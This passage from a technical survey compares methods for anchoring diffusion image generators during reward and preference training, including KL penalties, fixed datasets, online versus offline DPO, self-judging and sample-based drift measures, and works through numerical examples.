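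A per-update limit has the same weakness as a moving reference. In the single-reward runs, scores on prompts outside the training task rose and then fell under every method, though they fell less under Flow-DPPO. Ping and colleagues' objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, so the update limit can work alongside a fixed reference.

The reported KL values are useful for ranking methods, but they don't show that the models stayed close to the base in absolute terms. If the reported 0.0038 were the full divergence in nats, Pinsker's inequality would limit any change in a score out of 100 to about 4.4 points, but Flow-GRPO raised GenEval2 by 27.5 points, from 12.4 to 39.9. The reported value must therefore be an average over many quantities, presumably the thousands of values in each compressed image.

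### Holding a dataset fixed

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, doubt that a KL penalty on the model's own samples can work reliably. As the model is trained on the reward, its half-denoised images become unlike anything the reference model was trained on. The reference still outputs a velocity for them, but that velocity may be unreliable. In one video training run with a strong penalty, the measured KL levelled off halfway through, yet later videos had unrealistic noise textures.

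The true KL can also be large when the KL curve is flat. If half of a model's videos had a texture that the reference produced once in a thousand, the true divergence would be at least 2.8 nats, even with a perfect reference. Under either explanation, a stable KL doesn't prove that the images are good.

Their method, DDRL, measures the model on a fixed dataset instead. It combines the reward with ordinary denoising training on real images or videos, or on samples generated in advance by the base model. This corresponds to forward KL, which normally changes the ideal solution. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the solution with forward KL is

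$$p(x)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\Lambda-r(x)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ye and colleagues restore the usual exponential solution by replacing the reward with $-\exp(-(r-Z)/\beta)$, where $Z$ is a constant for the prompt. They prove that this works, but leave the transformation out of the version they train. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their experiments, and the untransformed objective is closer to the one with the forward-KL solution above.

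The experimental evidence is stronger. Ye and colleagues used DDRL to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, with the base model's images as the fixed dataset. Text accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly less than Flow-GRPO's 0.845. But when people compared images from the two methods, DDRL's share of wins was 22.1 percentage points higher. Flow-GRPO tended to simplify the scene and put a large caption in the middle. It also lowered ImageReward from the base model's 1.13 to 1.03, while DDRL kept it at 1.14.

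In the video experiments, fifteen researchers compared clips without knowing which model had made them. On the smaller of the two video models, the text-to-video reward rose from 0.408 to 0.715 with DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, and to 0.604 with DDRL. The researchers still preferred DDRL to DanceGRPO by 10.5 points, and to the untrained model by 22.9.

Ye and colleagues also suggest treating a rise of more than 10% in a model's denoising loss on the data as a warning sign, because outputs were mostly hacked beyond that point. Forward KL should protect variety too, because the loss rises when the model stops covering part of the dataset. But for images, they infer this protection from scores such as ImageReward, which can't detect repetition.

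### When the reference is far from the goal

All these methods are based on the assumption that some fixed or recent model is worth staying near. But in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) argue that a reference model hinders learning when the preferred images look very different from the images it generates, for example because people want a particular style. Their method, MaPO, uses no reference model. It widens the margin between winners and losers and makes the winners more likely.

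The closed-form solution shows when this mismatch matters. Suppose images in the desired style get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. If the style makes up 1% of the base model's output, the optimum at $\beta=0.2$ raises it to 60%. If it makes up one image in a million, the same $\beta$ raises it to only about 0.015%. A developer who wants the rarer style must use a much lower $\beta$, choose a different reference model or train on examples.

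MaPO takes the last of these routes. Its winner term keeps the model close to the preferred images instead of the base model, which works well if those images are at least as good as what the model already draws. Many of the winners in Pick-a-Pic were worse than what SDXL already drew. The winner term also can't preserve skills that the preferred images don't show. MaPO therefore best suits a developer who has good examples of one style and doesn't mind losing others.

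A penalty towards the base model doesn't rule out large changes. The Flow-GRPO model trained with such a penalty made large gains on prompts that specify where objects should be, although the base model already produced most of those arrangements, though only rarely.

### Whether the KL objective itself causes collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model can lose variety even when it is trained correctly. They argue that the distribution training aims for is itself narrow when beta is small, and that no beta makes a good but rare output as common as an equally good one that the base model favours.

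*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL term only opposes it. The two accounts agree on what happens at a small beta, and neither implies that removing the penalty would help. GARDO's unscaled runs on object prompts support this. Diversity ended at 15.91 without the penalty and 21.73 with it, although the penalised model had also learned less.

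A weak penalty can give worse results than the formula predicts when the network can't represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training then favours the model with the highest pass rate among those the network can represent, even if its outputs are much less varied. Suppose one model passes 99% of the time with a single layout and has a KL divergence of 3 nats from the base. Another passes 97% of the time with many layouts and has a divergence of 0.5 nats. The single-layout model scores higher on the training objective whenever beta is below 0.008.

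Raising beta doesn't necessarily restore all the kinds of output the model has stopped producing. In language-model experiments, *ARMOR* (2026) found that a stronger penalty greatly reduced reverse KL, while forward KL fell much more slowly. The models stayed near outputs that were likely under the reference model, but covered only some of them.

The reward can also correct the problem. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which the KL-regularised optimum reproduces a target with two separate clusters exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, MARA, keeps the KL term and gives good but rare outputs extra reward. To make a good output $y$ as common as another good output $z$ with the same reward, the bonus has to be

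$$\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

Suppose A and C both have a reward of 1 in the three-image example, with base probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. At $\beta=0.2$, the ordinary optimum gives them probabilities of about 0.66 and 0.33. Adding a bonus of 0.14 to C's reward makes them equally likely, at about 0.50 each.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models and a generator of chemical structures. Both supply the probabilities that its bonus requires, but image generators don't. GARDO's diversity weighting is easier to apply because it needs only the distances between images, but it has no comparable formula for its target distribution. GARDO may also need such a correction more than ordinary GRPO, because each reset of the reference lowers the effective beta and narrows the ideal distribution.

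## Fresh samples against fixed pairs: comparisons of online and offline training

In most experiments so far, DPO and its variants used fixed pairs, while GRPO and its variants used images the model had just generated. Differences in drift could therefore come from the loss or from the images. A few groups have run the DPO loss on both kinds of data, which comes closer to isolating the effect of fresh samples.

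### What a fresh comparison reveals

The far model in the three-image example generates A, B and C with probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. It fits the recorded pair, in which A beat B, as well as a much better model does, but it generates C almost every time.

Suppose a developer draws two new images from this model. Both are C 92% of the time, which makes the comparison useless. About 6% of the time, one is A and the other is C. If the judge prefers A, the DPO gradient pushes A up and C down with a weight of 0.985, compared with 0.25 for the old A-over-B pair. The old pair could not expose this error because it does not include C.

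This correction only works if the model also samples something better than C. A group of eight images includes an A only 22% of the time, and a group of 24 includes one 52% of the time. If A's probability had fallen to one in 10,000, only about one in 400 groups of 24 would include one. Fresh samples can reveal bad images that a model produces too often, but they rarely include good images that it has stopped producing, which a fixed dataset may still contain.

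The judge matters just as much. If it is a proxy that overrates C, the fresh comparison strengthens the error.

### When an update makes an image more likely

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a condition for one DPO update to make an output more likely. They work with language models, but the argument doesn't depend on what the outputs are. Write $f(y)$ for beta times the log-ratio of output $y$, so that the model implies a chance of $\sigma(f(y)-f(y'))$ that $y$ beats $y'$. Let $P_{\text{true}}(y)$ be the real chance that $y$ beats its opponents in the data, and $P_{\text{model}}(y)$ the chance that the model implies. For a small step of size $\alpha$,

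$$\Delta f(y) \approx 2\alpha\,\big(P_{\text{true}}(y)-P_{\text{model}}(y)\big)\,p_{\text{data}}(y)\,\Big(\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^2,$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(y)$ is how often $y$ appears in the training pairs. An output becomes more likely if the model underestimates its chance of winning and less likely if the model overestimates it. An output that never appears gets no update.

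With rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C and $\beta=1$, A beats C 73% of the time. The far model implies only 1.5%, so training raises A's probability quickly. At the ideal model (0.64, 0.24 and 0.12), the real and implied chances agree for every pair, so training on fresh pairs produces no change on average.

An automatic judge breaks this balance if it simply ranks images by score. A then beats B in every comparison, while the ideal model implies that A wins only 73% of them, so DPO keeps raising A's probability past the optimum. Most online experiments with image generators label pairs this way, taking the highest-scoring image in a group as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. Their training therefore has no natural stopping point, even with a frozen reference model.

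The theorem assumes that training can adjust each output's log-ratio separately. In a real network, outputs share weights, so an update for one can affect others. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model for one step on a single pair, the winner became more likely, the loser became less likely, and most other responses barely changed, though one with a similar meaning to the winner also became more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many winners became less likely, which they attribute partly to updates for one response affecting related ones. The condition is therefore a better guide to an isolated pair than to a full training run.

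### How fresh the samples have to be

In fully on-policy training, the current model generates new images for every update. Periodic refreshing takes less compute. A copy of the model generates the images until the developer replaces it with the latest version. The interval between refreshes can be a few dozen updates or a whole round of training on thousands of prompts, and longer intervals make the samples more outdated.

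A developer can also reuse old images and correct for how the model has changed since they were generated. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each image's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. The ratio $q_t$ in Flow-GRPO's loss applies the same correction to individual sampling steps during the short time that Flow-GRPO reuses a batch.

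These weights become unreliable when the two models differ a lot. Suppose the base model generated 100 images, of which 40 are A, 40 are B and 20 are C, and the current model is the far model. Each A gets a weight of 0.075, each B 0.025 and each C 4.8. The 20 C images carry 96% of the total weight, and the weighted average is about as noisy as one over 22 fresh images. If the far model instead generated the 100 images and they are reweighted for the near model, which generates A, B and C with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the average is about as noisy as one over only six fresh images. Reweighting also can't account for images that the old model never generated.

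### The same judge with two different samplers

The cleanest comparison of online and offline DPO is in the appendix to the Flow-GRPO paper. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward in one set of runs and GenEval in another. At every step, a model generated a group of images, and DPO trained on the best and worst of them. The offline version always used the frozen base model to generate the images, while the online version updated the generating model every 40 steps.

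The online and offline versions of DPO used the same reward, group size and rule for choosing pairs. Unlike ordinary training on a dataset, the offline version wasn't limited to a small set of stored images. The two versions differed mainly in whether the images came from the base model or from a recent version of the model being trained. Online DPO reached higher rewards than offline DPO, second only to Flow-GRPO.

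A likely reason is that the base model's images stop being informative. Once the model in training clearly separates the base model's good images from its bad ones, DPO gives those pairs less weight. A more recent version of the model makes newer mistakes, and its best images are better than the base model's best.

However, fresh samples did not remove the need for an anchor. When Liu and colleagues searched over beta for online DPO, smaller values were not always better, and very small ones made training collapse. Their comparison includes only reward curves, so it shows that fresh images help DPO gain reward, but not whether they reduce unwanted drift.

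### Online and offline training on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Hu and colleagues compared more combinations of data and loss while testing their own online method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization (Diff.-NPO). For the offline runs, they used images and human choices from Pick-a-Pic. For the online runs, the model generated eight images per prompt in 10 denoising steps. The researchers ranked these images by five automatic scores and used the images with the best and worst average ranks as the winner and the loser.

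The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each fine-tuned model beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to the same five scores:

| Method | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners alone, offline | 73.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Winners alone, online | 40.4 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 50.9 |
| DPO, offline | 73.3 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
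| DPO, online | 77.4 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 73.4 | 74.9 |
| Diff.-NPO, online | 81.6 | 84.6 | 60.3 | 85.1 | 80.8 | 78.5 |

Online DPO beats offline DPO on every score, by 9.8 points on average. Hu and colleagues conclude that pairs from the model itself match its current distribution better. That may be true, but the online run also trained on the same five scores later used to evaluate it, while the offline run trained on people's choices.

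The sizes of the gains suggest that the judge accounts for much of the online advantage. That advantage is only 4.1 points on PickScore, which was fitted to human choices from Pick-a-Pic and so already resembles the offline training signal. It is 19.3 points on ImageReward and 12.7 on HPS v2, which entered training only in the online run. CLIP's gain of 2.9 points doesn't fit this pattern, but CLIP scores improved little under any method.

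When the model trains on winners alone, the offline version does better, winning 71.4% of comparisons on average. The online version wins 50.9%, no better than the untrained model. Hu and colleagues attribute this to image quality, because the online images are made in 10 steps and are often poor, while the winners in Pick-a-Pic are generally better. On the larger SDXL, training on fresh winners made the model worse, and on Pick-a-Pic prompts it beat the original in only 28.8% of comparisons on PickScore.

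DPO can use the same poor images because both images in a pair have the flaws of 10-step sampling. It pushes the model toward the winner and away from the loser, so its effects on the shared flaws largely cancel. Training on winners alone only pushes the model toward them, so it learns their blur along with their better composition.

Hu and colleagues also write that offline training on winners does worse than preference optimisation, but their figures support this only for the online methods. Training on winners beats offline DPO on four of the five scores, though by only 0.1 points on PickScore. On this fairly weak generator, good images from other sources helped more than comparing winners with losers, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' results for the same model.

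### Online DPO that rises and then falls

Training on fresh samples can also be unstable. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own version of GRPO with an online version of DPO, using PickScore as the reward. Both were used to train FUDOKI, a generator that builds each image from 576 discrete tokens and changes them by random jumps. The DPO version took the best and worst images in each group and used the model that generated them as its reference, so nothing tied it to the original base model.

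Online DPO improved faster at first, but its PickScore began to fall after about 700 updates and kept falling. PickScore was the training reward, so this decline isn't reward hacking.

The missing anchor can't be the whole explanation either, because Wan and colleagues' version of GRPO also ran without a KL penalty, and its PickScore rose from 20.87 to 23.00 over 6,300 updates. GRPO's clipping, which the DPO loss lacks, may have limited its updates. Wan and colleagues don't test this, though, and they report only one DPO run, at one value of beta, so better tuning might have delayed or prevented the decline.

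Their GRPO results also show that online training without a penalty doesn't always do visible damage. With GenEval as the reward, the runs with and without a KL penalty both reached 0.93 after 3,300 updates. The penalised model did better on most other scores, but even the unpenalised one improved on five of them and lost only a little on the aesthetic score. Flow-GRPO's unpenalised GenEval run, by contrast, lost a great deal of image quality. Guidance may account for some of the difference, because a model sampled below its best has more room to improve on everything at once. These experiments sampled FUDOKI without guidance, which gives it a GenEval score of 0.61, while its developers report 0.77 with guidance.

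### Whether on-policy training stays closer to the base model

Theory gives a good reason to expect fresh samples to limit drift, but only in a narrow case. Suppose the judge only passes or fails images, and only images A and C pass. The base model draws them with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. If the developer generates images, discards the failures and trains on the rest, the model would ideally learn to draw A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. Of all models that produce only passing images, this one has the lowest reverse KL from the base model, at 0.51 nats.

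Now suppose the developer trains on an outside dataset of passing images that is 10% A and 90% C. The resulting model passes just as often, but its reverse KL is 1.22 nats because it has learned the dataset's proportions. Training on the model's own samples would have preserved the base model's proportions. With a pass-or-fail judge, training on fresh samples also stops by itself once every image passes, because there is nothing left to discard.

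Even if all eight images in a group are excellent, a judge that ranks them still places one first and another last. Training then keeps favouring whatever distinguishes the first from the last, and over many rounds this can move the model further from its base than training on a fixed dataset would.

Kim and colleagues analyse repeated rounds in a simple case where the output is a single number $y$ and the reward is $-(y-y^*)^2$, which is highest at the target $y^*$. The base model draws from a bell curve with mean $m_0$ and variance $v_0$. If each round reaches its optimum and becomes the reference for the next, then after $t$ rounds

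$$\text{mean} = y^* + \frac{\beta}{\beta+2tv_0}(m_0-y^*), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\beta v_0}{\beta+2tv_0}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and $v_0=1$, one round reduces both the distance to the target and the variance to a third of their original values, and ten rounds reduce both to one twenty-first. Kim and colleagues correctly present this as proof that online DPO converges to the right answer. But because the variance shrinks towards zero at the same rate as the distance, the outputs also lose all their variety in the limit. That is harmless when there is one right answer, but for the prompt "a dog" it would mean drawing the same dog every time.

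### Two anchors at once

Diff.-NPO addresses this by tying the model to both the base model and the previous version of itself. Hu and colleagues derive it as a game in which the model tries to produce images that beat those of its predecessor. In the ideal case, each round gives

$$p_{s+1}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\gamma}\;p_s(x)^{1-\gamma}\;\exp\!\big(W_s(x)/\eta\big),$$

where $p_s$ is the previous model, $W_s(x)$ is the chance that image $x$ beats one of that model's images, and $\eta$ limits the size of the change. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the anchors. At $\gamma=1$ only the base model counts, as in online DPO with a frozen reference. At $\gamma=0$ only the previous model counts.

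The long-run effect is easiest to see with a fixed reward $r$ in place of $W_s$. Each image's log-ratio to the base model is then multiplied by $1-\gamma$ and increased by $r/\eta$ in every round, apart from a constant that is the same for all images. For any positive $\gamma$ it settles at $r/(\gamma\eta)$, which is the ordinary optimum with a beta of $\gamma\eta$. In the three-image example with $\eta=1$, the probability of A develops as follows:

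| Weight on the base model, γ | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1/2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1 |

Anchoring to the base model also corrects errors already present when training starts. The far model draws C 96 times as often as B, although B and C have equal rewards and the base model draws C half as often as B. Training the far model with $\gamma=0$ never changes this ratio of C to B. With $\gamma=1/2$, the gap between the logarithm of the ratio and its value under the base model halves every round, and after five rounds the model draws C 0.59 times as often as B, close to the base model's 0.5.

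On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an even split between the anchors worked best overall:

| γ | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.26 | 27.79 | 0.69 | 5.75 |
| 8/9 | 21.40 | 27.92 | 0.80 | 5.79 |
| 1/2 | 21.48 | 28.02 | 0.89 | 5.88 |
| 1/3 | 21.34 | 27.76 | 0.78 | 5.79 |
| 1/9 | 21.29 | 27.89 | 0.81 | 5.90 |

Hu and colleagues read this as evidence that a model needs both anchors. But they kept beta at 5,000 for both online DPO and Diff.-NPO, so lowering $\gamma$ also weakened the total pull towards the base model, which may be a simpler explanation for the improvement. In the ideal case, online DPO with a frozen reference and a beta of 2,500 would produce the same model as Diff.-NPO with $\gamma=1/2$. Without that run, one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the second anchor and how much from offsetting a beta that was too large. The scores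 also don't measure variety, which is where the base anchor should matter most.

Without this combination of anchors, training may make pictures more attractive but less faithful to their prompts. SPIN, a self-play method, lacks the combination, according to Hu and colleagues. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, its released model had the highest aesthetic score, 5.97 compared with 5.51 for the original model, but its CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 33.23 to 32.54. Diff.-NPO raised both scores. SPIN's developers trained their model separately, so other differences could also explain the result.

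### When the model is its own judge

Online training must evaluate every new image, and a single automatic score can do this poorly. In *SAIL*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the model itself to rank its images. They first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, about 6% of Pick-a-Pic v2. They then generated eight images for each new prompt and ranked them by the model's implicit reward, which measures how much lower its denoising error on an image is than the initial model's, averaged over 10 draws of noise. The best and worst images formed a new training pair. They repeated this for three rounds of 10,000 to 20,000 prompts, using the latest model as the reference each time.

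With SAIL, the HPS v2 score on Pick-a-Pic prompts rose from 26.21 for the base model to 26.38 after training on the human pairs, and then to 26.49, 26.65 and 26.75 over the three rounds. Diffusion-DPO trained on the full human dataset scored 26.57. SAIL also scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward (0.233 compared with 0.206), but slightly lower on PickScore (21.00 compared with 21.07).

The self-labelled pairs contain no new human judgments, so SAIL's gains must come from applying what the model learned from 50,000 pairs to new prompts and to its own images, and perhaps from more training with a reference that changes every round. Self-labelling can also reinforce a model's mistakes. The far model's implicit reward at $\beta=1$ is 1.57 for C and −2.59 for A, so if it labelled its own images, it would wrongly label C as the better one and then train on that label.

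SAIL limits this danger by mixing human pairs into every round. Without them, the second round's HPS v2 score was 26.55 instead of 26.65, and PickScore fell below its first-round level. Images from different starting noise became similar, and the model's confidence in its own labels rose above 90%. The scores changed only slightly despite the visible loss of variety, as in other experiments that score one image at a time.

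SAIL tested the effect of the judge separately from that of the images by starting from the model trained on human pairs and using two different judges to rank freshly generated images for one round of training. With the model as its own judge, the aesthetic score rose from 5.42 to 5.46 and HPS v2 from 26.38 to 26.49. With an aesthetic predictor as the judge, the aesthetic score rose to 5.53, but HPS v2 fell to 26.35. The differences are small, but fresh images didn't stop the model from following a judge that scores only aesthetics.

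### Measuring drift with samples from both models

A one-step generator turns noise into a finished image in a single run of the network, so it has no denoising steps whose probabilities a KL penalty could compare. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, build both the preference signal and the anchor from samples alone. Their method, DrPO, generates 24 images for a prompt, uses a reward to order pairs of them, and converts every image into a list of features. Each image then gets a direction of movement in feature space:

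$$V = V_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,V_{\text{ref}} .$$

The preference part, $V_{\text{pref}}$, points towards nearby winners and away from nearby losers. For the reference part, the frozen base model generates images for the same prompt, and $V_{\text{ref}}$ points towards those images and away from the current model's own. $V_{\text{ref}}$ approximates the direction that lowers the reverse KL. If the model starts generating the same image repeatedly, its samples crowd together in feature space, and the push away from them counteracts this.

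On SDXL-Turbo, DrPO raised PickScore, the aesthetic score and ImageReward above the base model's. It also had the largest gains among the one-step methods that don't need the reward's gradient, though methods that use the gradient still led on several scores. DrPO's anchor requires fresh images from both the base model and the current one, but the base model's images don't need labels.

Jiang and colleagues also describe an offline version, which replaces the ranked samples with winners and losers from a dataset and keeps the reference part the same. In their formula, the preference force weakens with distance, so a dataset image unlike anything the model generates has almost no effect. This protects the model from badly matched pairs but also limits what it can learn from them.

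### Why developers still use fixed pairs

Generating and scoring fresh samples takes a lot of computation. In Hu and colleagues' online runs, each batch has 2,048 pairs, and each pair requires eight images. One batch therefore takes 16,384 images, at least 163,840 runs of the network to generate them, and 81,920 automatic scores. A developer who trains on a stored dataset can skip these steps.

The larger advantage of a fixed dataset is that people can label it. Annotators could not keep up with thousands of new pairs per update, so online training almost always relies on automatic scores, which have blind spots. In practice the choice is often between older images labeled by people and current images scored automatically. Neither the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 nor the one in the Flow-GRPO appendix shows what would happen with fresh images and fresh human labels.

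Fixed data can also contain better images than the model can produce, though this helps a weak generator more than a strong one. A developer should compare the dataset's images with those the model generates at full sampling quality before choosing between fixed pairs and fresh samples.

Mixed designs try to keep some of the advantages of both fresh samples and fixed pairs. In a language-model experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the winners in an existing preference dataset with the reference model's best responses, as scored by a reward model. The resulting model beat one trained on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, in which the improved model supplied the winners, the figure was 58.6%. These gains are modest, and they combine the effects of two changes, since the new winners scored higher and also came from a model closer to the one being trained.

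For image generators, a more promising combination is to learn preferences from human-labelled pairs and use fresh images only to measure drift. Song and colleagues did this for language models by adding a KL penalty, computed on unlabelled samples, to DPO, and the offline version of DrPO has the same structure. This combination needs no proxy judge, and because the drift estimate needs no labels, a developer can generate as many images for it as the budget allows.
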